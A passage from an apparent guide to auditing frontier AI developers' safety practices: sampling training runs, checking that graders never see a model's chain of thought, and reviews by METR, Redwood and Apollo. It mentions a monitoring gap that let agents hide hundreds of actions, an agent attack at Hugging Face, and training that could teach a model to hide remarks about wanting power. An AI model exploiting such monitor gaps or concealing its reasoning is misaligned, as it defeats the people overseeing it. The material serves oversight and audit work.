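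At least a quarter of the sample must be random, which means two sites in a sample of seven. The certifier chooses the rest to be as different from one another as possible, based on factors such as complaints, earlier audit results and recent changes. The 55% chance at Company A assumes that all seven projects are chosen at random. If the auditor chose five by judgement and all five were sound, the two random ones would include a failing run only 22% of the time. An auditor with good judgement would do much better, but nobody can calculate by how much.

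MD 1 sets no target for the chance of finding a failing site, and the chance varies greatly with the size of the organisation. The table assumes an entirely random sample and a failure rate of 10%.

| Sites | Sites examined | Chance of finding at least one failing site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 40 | 7 | 55% |
| 100 | 10 | 67% |
| 400 | 20 | 88% |
| 1,700 | 42 | 99% |

The rule works well for a bank with 1,700 branches but badly for an organisation with 10 or 40 sites. AI developers have few large projects, so it would work badly for them too. IAF requires a larger sample when the work is complex or risky, but lets the certifier decide how much larger.

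Repeat visits are more useful for auditing a bank than they would be for auditing an AI developer. Over a three-year cycle, a certifier might visit 15 of a bank's 40 branches, seven in the first year and four in each of the next two. If the choices are random and do not overlap, the certifier has an 86% chance of finding at least one of four failing branches. The branches are still there in the third year, but a developer's training runs from the first year have finished and been replaced by others. An auditor who examines four of this year's 40 projects has only a 36% chance of finding at least one of this year's four failures.

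Under IAF's rules, if a certifier finds a major nonconformity at one site, the whole organisation cannot be certified until it corrects the problem, and it cannot avoid this by dropping the site from the scope. The organisation must also investigate whether other sites have the same fault. Certification can therefore depend heavily on which sites the certifier visits.

IAF, which wrote the rule, closed on 1 January 2026, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over its work. ANAB, the US accreditation body, tells certifiers in *Global Accreditation Cooperation* that existing requirements continue to apply during the transition. The edition is still MD 1:2023, but IAF gives its issue date as 18 October 2023, four months after the version described here, so a certifier should check the wording of the later issue. MD 1 was not among the documents under revision that IAF (2025)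 recommended its successor take over, so a new rule does not seem imminent.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 does not appear to set its own sample size for AI audits. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) has a clause on multi-site sampling, but NABCB's checklist, which lists the AI standard's additions alongside the general rules for certifiers, shows no addition for that clause. Under the general rule, a certifier may sample sites that carry out the same activity, but must document the reason for its sampling plan. According to a note, sampling is not appropriate when the sites do different things.

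All of these rules are about sites, so they apply to projects only by analogy. A certifier could satisfy the square-root rule by visiting two of an AI developer's three offices, but would still have to decide how many training runs to examine. When calculating audit time, IAF also counts a shared online work environment as a single site, however many projects staff run there.

The analogy is still useful if the auditor also adopts its limit on sampling. IAF allows sampling only among sites that do very similar work. Auditors must visit all the other sites at the first audit and at recertification, and 30% of them in each year between. Company A's 30 updates are probably similar enough to sample, but its ten large runs probably aren't, because each uses new methods. The auditor would then examine all ten large runs and six of the updates (the square root of 30, rounded up). Examining these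 16 projects is more than twice the work of examining a sample of seven, but it finds all four failing runs.

### Projects run by the same team

Projects from the same team tend to resemble one another because the same people apply the safeguards. Suppose an auditor examines 20 projects, five from each of four teams, at a company with many more teams. After two or three projects from a careful team, the auditor can guess what that team's others will look like, and learns less from each.

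Statisticians measure the resemblance by the correlation between results from the same team, written ρ. If each result has variance σ², the 20 results together contribute 20σ² to the variance of their sum. Each result is also correlated with the four others from its team, which adds 20 × 4 × ρσ². The variance is therefore larger than for independent runs by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of runs per team. With five runs per team and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 20 runs carry as much information about the company as 20 / 3, or about 7, independent runs. If 90% of the runs pass, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 12 percentage points, instead of the 7 that 20 independent runs would give.

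This correlation is the counterpart of *s* for teams within one company. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the true value could be near zero if teams are not free to vary a safeguard.

Clustering also affects how an auditor should search for failures. For example, an organisation might have 40 projects in eight teams of five, with all four failing projects in one team.

| Invented example: how the auditor chooses | Projects examined | Chance of finding a failing project |
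|---|---|---|
| Every project from two random teams | 10 | 25% |
| At random from all 40 | 10 | 70% |
| One random project from each of the eight teams | 8 | 80% |

Examining every project in two teams is convenient because the auditor has fewer people to meet and fewer systems to learn, but it gives by far the worst chance of finding a failure. Examining one project from each team takes less work and is more likely to find one. IAF similarly recommends that when a company has regional offices, the sample of local branches should include at least one under each office. If the auditor finds a failure, they should examine the rest of that team's projects.

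### How CMMI draws its sample

Most schemes leave the choice of projects largely to the assessor. CMMI, unusually, has published rules for choosing projects at random, which it introduced after companies abused a looser system. According to Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2025), appraisers and companies used to negotiate which projects to include, so a company with 100 projects could offer just one. The Software Engineering Institute then set three as the normal minimum, and companies picked their three well in advance.

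Since version 2.0, the CMMI Institute's own system has chosen the projects. Under the policy in the institute's *CMMI Appraisal* (2025), the lead appraiser submits the list of projects and requests a sample between 60 and 35 days before the appraisal team starts its main work. The institute's *Randomly Generated Samples* (2023) adds that the appraiser must accept the sample at least 30 days before that start. The company can therefore have a month or more to prepare the chosen projects. If it postpones the appraisal by up to 30 days for business reasons, it can keep the same sample, so it could have nearly 90 days' notice.

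The appraisal's sponsor, the manager who commissions it for the company, can ask for a particular project when the appraiser first requests the sample. The sponsor might have a good reason, such as a customer's interest in that project, but could also ask for the company's best one. If a sound project took one of the seven places at Company A, the chance of finding a failing run would fall from 55% to 50%. Appraisers can also add projects from the submitted list before they settle the sample, which can only raise that chance.

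A CMMI appraisal team samples practice areas (groups of related practices) as well as projects, so it may examine one project for planning and risk management and another for requirements and peer reviews. CMMI Institute's *Scoping an Organizational Unit for Sampling* (2020) describes how the appraiser first labels each pairing of project and practice area as eligible, ineligible or "not yet". A pairing is eligible once the project has carried out at least one practice in the area. If the project has not reached some of the area's other practices, the team must find evidence of them in other projects.

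This saves work, but a project can be in the sample without anyone examining the part of it that failed. Suppose Company A's four runs failed in risk management, and the team examines only three of the seven sampled projects for risk management. The chance of finding a failure is then 28%, because the effective sample is three. A reader told that an appraisal covered seven projects should ask how many of them the team examined for the safeguard in question. Ask the CMMI Appraiser also expresses reservations about these partial samples, and reports that the system sometimes picks fewer than three projects.

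The scheme does use a form of stratification. CMMI Institute's *Domain Sampling Factor* explains that, since January 2024, an appraisal covering more than one domain, such as development and services, has had to account for the differences between them in its sample. A similar rule for an AI developer could separate training runs, evaluations, internal deployments and releases.

The lead appraiser can reject the first sample and ask for a second, then reject that and ask for a third, which is binding. An appraiser might have an honest reason to reject a sample, such as a key witness being away. The policy itself does not list acceptable reasons, although it refers appraisers to the method document for further requirements. In the worst case, the company knows which projects are failing and the appraiser rejects samples to suit the company.

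At Company A, each random sample of seven has a 55% chance of including a failing run. If the appraiser rejects every such sample until no more rejections are allowed, the team examines a failing run only when all three samples contain one. The chance of that is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or 17%.

| Invented example: what the appraiser does with samples that contain a failing run | Chance that the team examines a failing run |
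|---|---|
| Accepts the first sample, whatever it contains | 55% |
| Rejects half of them, while that is allowed | 39% |
| Rejects all of them, while that is allowed | 17% |
| Also escapes the third sample by opening a new appraisal record | 3% |

The last row is possible because an appraiser who cannot accept the third sample can create a new appraisal record and start again, with the same notice periods. The calculation assumes that the new record brings three more samples. The CMMI Institute would at least have a record of the requests, so someone who checked it could spot a suspicious pattern. There is no public evidence that appraisers misuse restarts, but publishing the number of rejected samples with each rating would take little effort and remove much of the doubt.

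The policy has a more serious problem for AI. A company can extend its rating with a sustainment appraisal, a follow-up to the full one, for which CMMI Institute randomly selects only from projects in the earlier appraisal. That may be acceptable for a software contract that runs for years, but at a frontier developer it would leave out every training run that began since the full appraisal, including the one for the newest and probably most capable model.

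### What financial auditors do

Accountants have long had to decide how many of a company's branches or subsidiaries to visit. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit planning, AS 2101, requires auditors to do more work at locations with a greater risk of a material misstatement (an error large enough to affect investors' decisions), rather than apply a square-root rule. They consider how much money passes through a location, how far head office controls its records, and whether a risk there could also exist elsewhere. They also vary their work from year to year so that managers cannot predict it.

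This is a better model for AI than the square-root rule because it starts from the risk at each location. However, a financial auditor can often leave out a branch that handles 1% of a company's revenue because it can usually distort the accounts only a little, but a model in an evaluation that uses 1% of a developer's computing power can still attack another company. An AI auditor therefore needs a specific reason to leave out a small project, such as a weak model or no network connection.

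Under ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, auditors may examine every item, choose specific items or draw a sample. If they choose specific items, such as the largest invoices, they can't project the results onto the rest. An AI auditor who examines the three largest runs should follow the same rule and report on them separately.

Accountants accept very small samples for controls that operate infrequently. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' guide to audit sampling suggests testing a monthly control in two to four months and a weekly one in five to nine weeks. If a monthly control failed once in the year, testing two to four months would find the failure 17% to 33% of the time. That can be reasonable in accounting, where the same clerk may perform the same reconciliation every month and a serious error should also show up in other tests of the accounts.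 Neither condition holds for ten training runs with different teams and methods, so an AI auditor should not use these sample sizes.

### When to examine every project

Sampling suits Company A's 30 updates because it estimates how common lapses are. Missing one lapse would make the estimate slightly wrong and probably do little harm. Sampling is a poor way to look for a single failure that could be disastrous. When only one project fails, the chance of missing it equals the share of projects left unexamined. To have a 95% chance of finding one failing project out of 40, the auditor must examine 38. With ten large runs, examining nine gives a 90% chance, so a 95% chance requires examining all ten.

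ISA 500 also suggests that auditors may examine every item when there are only a few large ones, or when the risk is significant and other methods would not produce enough evidence. Large training runs at a frontier developer meet both conditions. There are also few enough runs to make this practical, since auditing ten runs should cost little compared with the runs themselves.

An auditor can find some faults without sampling projects or visiting each one. If runs share scoring code, the auditor can test that code once for all of them. When a safeguard leaves a trace that software can read, the auditor can use a full-population test to check all 40 projects and keep their own time for matters that need judgement.

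An auditor may still not have time to examine all ten large runs thoroughly. If one of them is failing, examining only seven leaves a 30% chance of missing it. The auditor will often do better to check fewer safeguards in each of the ten, starting with those whose failure would do the most damage.

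## How to check what one project did

Suppose the auditor has selected one of Company A's ten large training runs and wants to know whether that run followed one safeguard, the rule that graders must not see the chain of thought. A grader is anything that computes a reward, whether ordinary code, a language model or a preference model. This hypothetical run used reinforcement learning for eight weeks, with 200 environments and 5 million episodes.

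### From a promise to a testable statement

Companies seldom write their promises with an auditor in mind. OpenAI, for example, says that it will "still aim to avoid" grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. The auditor needs a version that the records could contradict:

> No grader received any part of the model's chain of thought at any point in this run, except in environments that the head of training had exempted before the run used them.

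The wording settles questions that people would otherwise argue about once they knew the result. "Received" is stricter than "used", so a script that gets the whole transcript but reads only the final answer still breaks the rule. The stricter word is useful because an auditor can see what a grader received much more easily than what influenced it, and because a small change to the script could make it start reading the reasoning.

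Monitors are a harder case because they may need to read the reasoning to catch cheating. If the company lowers the reward whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the monitor is acting as a grader and the statement should cover it. If staff only read the alarms, the monitor isn't acting as a grader. If the company drops flagged episodes from training, the model learns only from reasoning that did not set off the alarm, which is a weaker form of the same pressure. The auditor and the company should agree in writing how to treat dropped episodes before anyone opens the records.

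The auditor can use that statement to test whether the safeguard operated. To test the safeguard's design, the auditor needs a second statement, such as "if a grader did receive the reasoning, an automatic check would report it within a day". A run in which no grader received the reasoning would pass the first test, but it would fail the second if it had no such check.

Sometimes the company will reply that the auditor has misread its policy. The auditor should then record that the company had no clear rule, rather than that staff broke one. Redwood Research attributes the exposure in Claude Opus 4 to this kind of miscommunication about what a policy meant.

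### Following the rule through the run

The auditor next works out what would exist if staff had followed the rule, starting from the policy.

| Stage | Trace the run should have left | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The version in force when the run began | Kinds of grader that the rule leaves out |
| Run configuration | The file listing environments, graders and code versions, with every later change | An environment that passes the full transcript to its grader |
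| Grader inputs | The exact text that each grader received | Any of the model's reasoning |
| Stored samples | Saved episodes with their reasoning, answer and reward | Material for repeating the scoring |
| Sign-off | Approval for the start and for each change | Who approved it, when, and what they had seen |

The best copy of the configuration is the one the computing cluster saved when the job started, because someone may have edited the copy in the team's folder since then. Staff usually change the configuration during a long run, stopping it to fix something or add environments and then restarting from a checkpoint. If Company A's team changed the configuration 11 times, the auditor needs all 12 versions.

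If the company saved the grader inputs, software can search all 5 million for the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. It should also search for sentences that match the stored reasoning, since a bug can strip out the markers and leave the reasoning.

If the company saved only the transcripts and rewards, the auditor has to rebuild the inputs by re-performance, which means running stored episodes through the version of the scoring code that the run used and recording what reaches the grader. A random sample of episodes can miss a fault confined to one environment. If the faulty environment accounts for 5,000 episodes, or 0.1% of the run, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 63% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.999^1000). Taking one episode from each of the 200 environments is certain to find the fault if the environment exposes the reasoning every time. If it does so one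 time in ten, taking 29 episodes from each environment, or 5,800 in total, gives a 95% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9^29). The auditor should also sample episodes from before and after each configuration change, because an error can begin late in a run, as one did with Claude Opus 4.6.

As a good second test, the auditor can insert a distinctive nonsense phrase into the reasoning of a few test episodes and run them through a copy of the scoring system. If the phrase appears in a grader's input, the reasoning can reach that grader. The auditor can then deliberately create such a route and see whether the company's automatic check detects it.

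Establishing whether an exposure changed the model is much harder. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with blind graders, which could not, and found no large difference. But Redwood Research pointed out that the two kinds agreed about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions. If blind graders disagree 3% of the time, which was Redwood's guess, the comparison could not reveal an effect in 1% of cases. An auditor can therefore be confident that a grader received the reasoning and still not know how much harm this did.

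Interviews are most useful after the auditor has read the records and knows what to ask. The engineer who added an environment in week five can add another while the auditor watches. The person who maintains the automatic check can say when it last blocked something and what the team did next. If somebody mentions that the check was off for a weekend, the auditor should look for the gap in its log. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Employees may also mention records the auditor didn't know existed, such as a chat thread in which the team decided to skip a step.

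For every exception, the auditor records when it began and ended, which environments and how many episodes it affected, and who approved it. The time of approval should come from the approval system, because anyone can type an earlier date on a form. This time shows whether the approver allowed the exposure in advance or, at best, accepted it afterwards. The auditor also records whether the approver had a launch that depended on the run. If nobody approved the exposure, either nobody noticed it or someone noticed and didn't report it.

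A serious exception calls for a longer investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or review such investigations. The researchers would need to run the models and analyse the training data to establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether the behaviour came from the training.

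### What each kind of evidence can miss

The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest for a typical question about a project.

| Evidence | In Company A's run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The head of training says that graders can't see the reasoning | Anything the speaker doesn't know or won't admit |
| Document | The policy forbids it | Whether anybody followed the policy |
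| Contemporaneous record | Configurations and grader inputs saved during the run | Events that nobody logged, and faults in the logging |
| Observation | The auditor watches an engineer add an environment | What people did earlier, or do when nobody is watching |
| Re-performance | The auditor puts stored episodes through the scoring code | Episodes outside the sample, and differences between the copy and the original system |

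Whether documents or direct observation give better evidence depends on the question. AS 2201, the US standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, ranks observation below inspection of documents. Documents are also better evidence about a finished training run, because the auditor can no longer observe it. For a safeguard still in use, such as staff responding to a monitor's alarms, watching the staff for an hour unannounced may give better evidence than a well-kept log.

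Re-performance can mislead if the auditor uses the wrong version of the code. If a Company A engineer noticed an exposure in week six and quietly fixed it, today's scoring code would pass every test, and the auditor would find the five weeks of exposure only by testing the older version. Re-performance also can't show whether the person who signed the approval understood it, so the auditor has to talk to that person.

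Several weak pieces of evidence can also look stronger than they are when they share a source. A manager's statement, a slide for the board and a paragraph in a published report may all come from one email, and if that email was wrong, all three are wrong. The auditor should trace each back to its source before treating any of them as confirming the others.

### A pass and two kinds of failure

Here are three ways that the audit of Company A's run could turn out.

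| Invented results | Pass | Failure of design | Failure of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Covers every kind of grader | Covers only graders that are language models | Covers every kind of grader |
| Run configuration | All 12 versions remove the reasoning | All 12 versions follow the policy | Version 7 adds two environments that don't remove it |
| Grader inputs | No reasoning in 5 million episodes | Ordinary scoring code received it in 250,000 | Graders received it in 30,000 |
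| Automatic check | Catches a deliberate exposure | Ignores ordinary code | Works, but staff had switched it off |
| Sign-off | Before the start and before each change | Before the start and before each change | Missing for version 7 |

In the middle column, staff followed the policy in full and 5% of episodes were still exposed, so retraining them would not help. The company has to rewrite the policy and extend the check, then search its other runs, because any run under the same policy could have the same fault.

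The exposure in the last column was smaller, at 0.6% of episodes, but someone broke a rule that would have prevented it. The auditor should find out why the team could switch off the check. If any team can do so without permission, the safeguard also has a design fault, and the auditor should ask the same question about the other nine runs.

The auditor may also be unable to reach a conclusion. If Company A deleted its stored episodes and grader inputs from the last three weeks, the auditor can report on the first five weeks but must record the last three as undetermined. Counting them as a pass would reward the company for deleting the evidence.

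### METR's review of a claim about automated research

Outside reviewers have so far published more about whether a developer's claims hold up than about whether a project followed a rule. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. That part argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

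METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

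METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also objected to the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 49% would have given the same answer. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured them, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

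METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR based its own judgement on its tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

In the ranking's terms, Anthropic's main evidence was statements, which METR checked against documents, including the survey questions and written answers about the follow-ups. This let METR find a miscounted answer and a badly designed question. METR does not describe interviewing the 16 people or repeating the survey, either of which might have shown what they really thought.

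METR published two versions of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the miscount. The updated version no longer lists the miscount as an issue, and METR recommends that readers use the original. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it or ask for redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

The review took nine weeks from its official start on 6 March. By the time it came out, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover. Such reviews are also not yet routine. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of Anthropic's August 2026 report but had not.

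One of METR's other objections has aged well. It had said that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research without automating all of it. In November, METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own work probably explained most of the increase, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

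For that report, METR had much better evidence than a survey. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of its models' progress and interviews with researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted much of the public version, including some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help others go faster. Readers therefore have to take more on trust than they did with the survey.

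### Access to a single training run

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | First of two planned assessments; the scope of the second is not final |
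| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

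METR's work comes closest to an audit of one project. Within the run, METR will set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints, read episodes from training and evaluation, and see the records of OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

However, METR will be looking for misbehaviour by the model, and a run can break the grader rule without causing misbehaviour that METR can see. OpenAI's list of METR's access does not mention scoring code or grader inputs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can receive source code if their evaluation needs it, so METR may get the code. Without either the scoring code or the grader inputs, METR could read the model's reasoning in every episode and still not know whether a grader had read it too.

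Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had asked for more access in October. METR wrote that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

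Apollo may come closer to examining the grader rule, because the first claim it will assess is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. To test that claim properly, Apollo would have to look at what training rewarded. It will have relevant training data and records of interventions in training, and it will talk with researchers.

Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to a finding, Apollo can say so. Requiring this support is sensible, since an auditor should look for the record behind what someone says in an interview, but that record may be unavailable. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is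 not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the assessments, that no standards for them exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. On the published terms, that is right. An assessor might come across a broken rule, but nobody has the job of picking a rule and following it through the run.

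An earlier pilot at OpenAI was closer to re-performance. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, with access to code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The researchers could find these design flaws without knowing whether any agent had exploited them. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

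Anthropic has offered the fullest access so far. In October it gave six METR staff access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The grader check needs none of the excluded information, so the METR staff could probably do almost all of the check.

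### Cost, secrecy and disruption

An auditor can often repeat a step that takes little compute without repeating one that takes a lot. Rescoring 5,800 of Company A's episodes, for example, covers about 0.1% of the run's episodes and requires no training. Developers can reasonably object that outsiders cannot repeat everything. OpenAI has described large worst-case experiments that need infrastructure and expertise rarely found outside the major developers, and it asked assessors to review the methods and evidence for these instead.

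People are scarcer than computing power. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to understand. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab.

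Krell is probably right about auditing a whole company, but checking whether one run followed one rule is a much smaller job. Most of it is ordinary software auditing, such as comparing versions, searching logs and checking approvals, which does not require experience of evaluating frontier models. The few people who have that experience could focus on judging whether the safeguard would work.

Companies worry that evaluators will take what they learn to rivals. In the OpenAI pilot, the company accompanied both researchers and made them use its own devices, which never left the building. The auditor can also publish the result for one rule without publishing any code. A count of exposed episodes may be more sensitive because others could use it to estimate the size of the run. Redwood Research thought the scale of reinforcement learning was the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account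 of its grading errors. Even a tiny share of a huge run could involve more training than almost any study of how quickly such errors damage a model's reasoning, although OpenAI's own experiments partly addressed this. If the company keeps the figure secret, an auditor who has seen it can still say whether it changes the conclusion.

An auditor who reads stored records after a run doesn't delay it, but by then staff may already be using the model. Checking before the run can delay its start, so the check has to be quick. The planted-phrase test is quick enough to run automatically whenever someone adds an environment, and the later audit can then check whether the test ran each time and how staff responded to its alarms.

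An internal audit team could do much of this work with fewer access problems. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a team that reports to the board and is designed to have unrestricted access to company information. They distinguish audits of models, of the technical and organisational systems around them, and of governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, go out of date fastest and can delay releases. Governance audits are cheap and stay current for longer, but would not by themselves reveal a bug in scoring code.

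The grader check doesn't fit neatly into one of these groups. It concerns how a company trained a model, but it relies on logs and access controls, which Gomez and colleagues say auditors with ordinary IT and security skills can examine. It will therefore probably cost less than a typical model audit. But it needs what they call operational and technical information, such as interviews, logs and code, so an auditor who receives only policies and organisation charts cannot do it.

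Gomez and colleagues argue for a mixed team, with a chief audit executive inside the company and specialists from outside, because this lets the company restrict its most sensitive material to a few people while keeping some outside scrutiny. A mixed team also helps with timing, because an internal auditor can ask staff before a run begins to keep the grader inputs, whereas an outsider who arrives six months later can use only the records that remain.

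The internal team's weakness is its lack of independence, since the company employs it and the public sees only what the board releases. An outside auditor can reduce this problem by repeating some of the team's tests, as financial auditors do when they rely on a client's internal audit. At Company A, the auditor might rescore a few hundred of the 5,800 episodes without telling the internal team which ones. If the results match, the auditor has good reason to trust the rest of that test, with much less work than repeating all of it.

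## How to test one safeguard across every project

Rescoring 5,800 episodes tests one rule in one of Company A's runs. Nobody could repeat that work by hand for the company's 39 other projects, but software can sometimes do it. A full-population test checks one safeguard on every project or record instead of a sample, so the result doesn't depend on which seven projects the auditor picked. The result can still be wrong if the software makes mistakes or the records are incomplete.

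### What the records must contain

Testing every project works only if breaking the rule leaves a trace that software can read. Breaking many safeguards does leave one, but a test that finds no violations can still leave important questions unanswered.

| Safeguard | Trace that software can search | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Graders must not see the chain of thought | Saved grader inputs, or the scoring configuration | Whether something else made the reasoning less honest |
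| Staff may not use a model until it passes a test | Times of the test result and of each checkpoint's first use | Whether the test was any good |
| A monitor must cover every internal agent | Agent sessions, matched to the monitor's log | Whether the monitor would notice an attack |
| Managers must delay a release if the evidence of safety is weak | Minutes and a signature, at best | Almost everything that matters |

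The records must also be complete. Suppose the training log for one of Company A's runs contains 5 million rewards, but the company saved only 4.6 million grader inputs. A search of the saved inputs covers 92% of the run. If a full disk lost the other 8% at random, the gap hardly matters. But the missing inputs could be every episode from 16 of the 200 environments, and the search would miss any fault in those 16. The auditor should therefore compare the two counts for each environment and each week, as well as for the whole run.

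Projects without usable records need their own category. Suppose an error-free search of Company A's 40 projects finds that 31 complied with the rule, three broke it and six have no usable records. The number that broke the rule is then between three and nine. If the company reports only that 31 of 34 projects complied, it leaves out the six whose compliance is unknown.

### OpenAI's search of its past training

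OpenAI's search for graded reasoning is the main public example of such a test at a frontier developer. The rule against grading reasoning is well suited to this test because whether a grader could read the reasoning depends on code and settings, which a company can keep long after a run ends. Redwood Research describes how an automatic scan of past runs found the lapses in several GPT-5 models, whereas Anthropic's larger error, which affected three models, went unnoticed for a long time.

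Unlike a list of known incidents, a scan can also provide evidence that a run complied. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was unaffected. A clean result is weaker evidence if the system often misses exposures, and Redwood's review doesn't give the system's error rate.

What such a system is likely to miss depends on how it works. One that reads configuration files would miss a bug that makes the code ignore its configuration. One that searches grader inputs for the model's own words could miss cases where another model summarised the transcript before the grader saw it. Redwood describes the affected graders as language models. If OpenAI searched only for those, it would have missed ordinary scoring code that read the reasoning. Either method would also miss runs whose records no longer exist.

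OpenAI separately investigated whether the exposures had done any harm, and Redwood Research's review focused mainly on that investigation. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have raised about deploying the models.

Besides comparing graders, OpenAI relied on a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI has published data and code for monitorability tests, but outsiders can repeat only some of them because others rely on private or restricted data.

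Redwood Research was more worried about rare remarks than about the average. Suppose a model mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers its score only in those episodes. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this would happen in 15 of every million episodes. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Over a very large training run, the model might learn to leave out such remarks, and the monitorability score might not change. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed such remarks. OpenAI staff thought this scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

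So how convincing the evidence is depends on how far the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood found the analysis very reasonable if the reader assumes that the undisclosed facts favour OpenAI, and the case somewhat weaker if the reader ignores every claim that OpenAI did not support. If the reader suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence to persuade, Redwood called the post "absolutely not convincing". An auditor could usefully say which of these attitudes a conclusion requires.

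### What a detector gets wrong

Suppose a company scans 10,000 training environments for one fault, and 1% of them have it. The detector catches 90% of the faulty environments and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones.

| Invented figures | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 31% of the flags are real, because the detector wrongly flags 2% of sound environments, which outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1. Somebody has to examine all 288 flags before the company can say how many faults it has found. The share of real flags also falls as faults become rarer. If the company cuts the faults to 0.1% of environments, the same detector will produce nine true alarms and about 200 false ones, and staff may stop taking the alarms seriously.

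Examining the flags will not reveal the ten faults the detector missed. OpenAI had GPT-4o read another model's reasoning for signs of cheating on coding tasks. It found the monitor very successful, and noted that the monitor had flagged every example OpenAI presented. Such examples illustrate what a monitor can catch, but they can't be used to estimate how much it misses.

To estimate the misses, the auditor has to check some unflagged environments at random. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 of the 9,712 and finds three faults:

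estimated misses = 9,712 × 3 / 3,000 = 9.7

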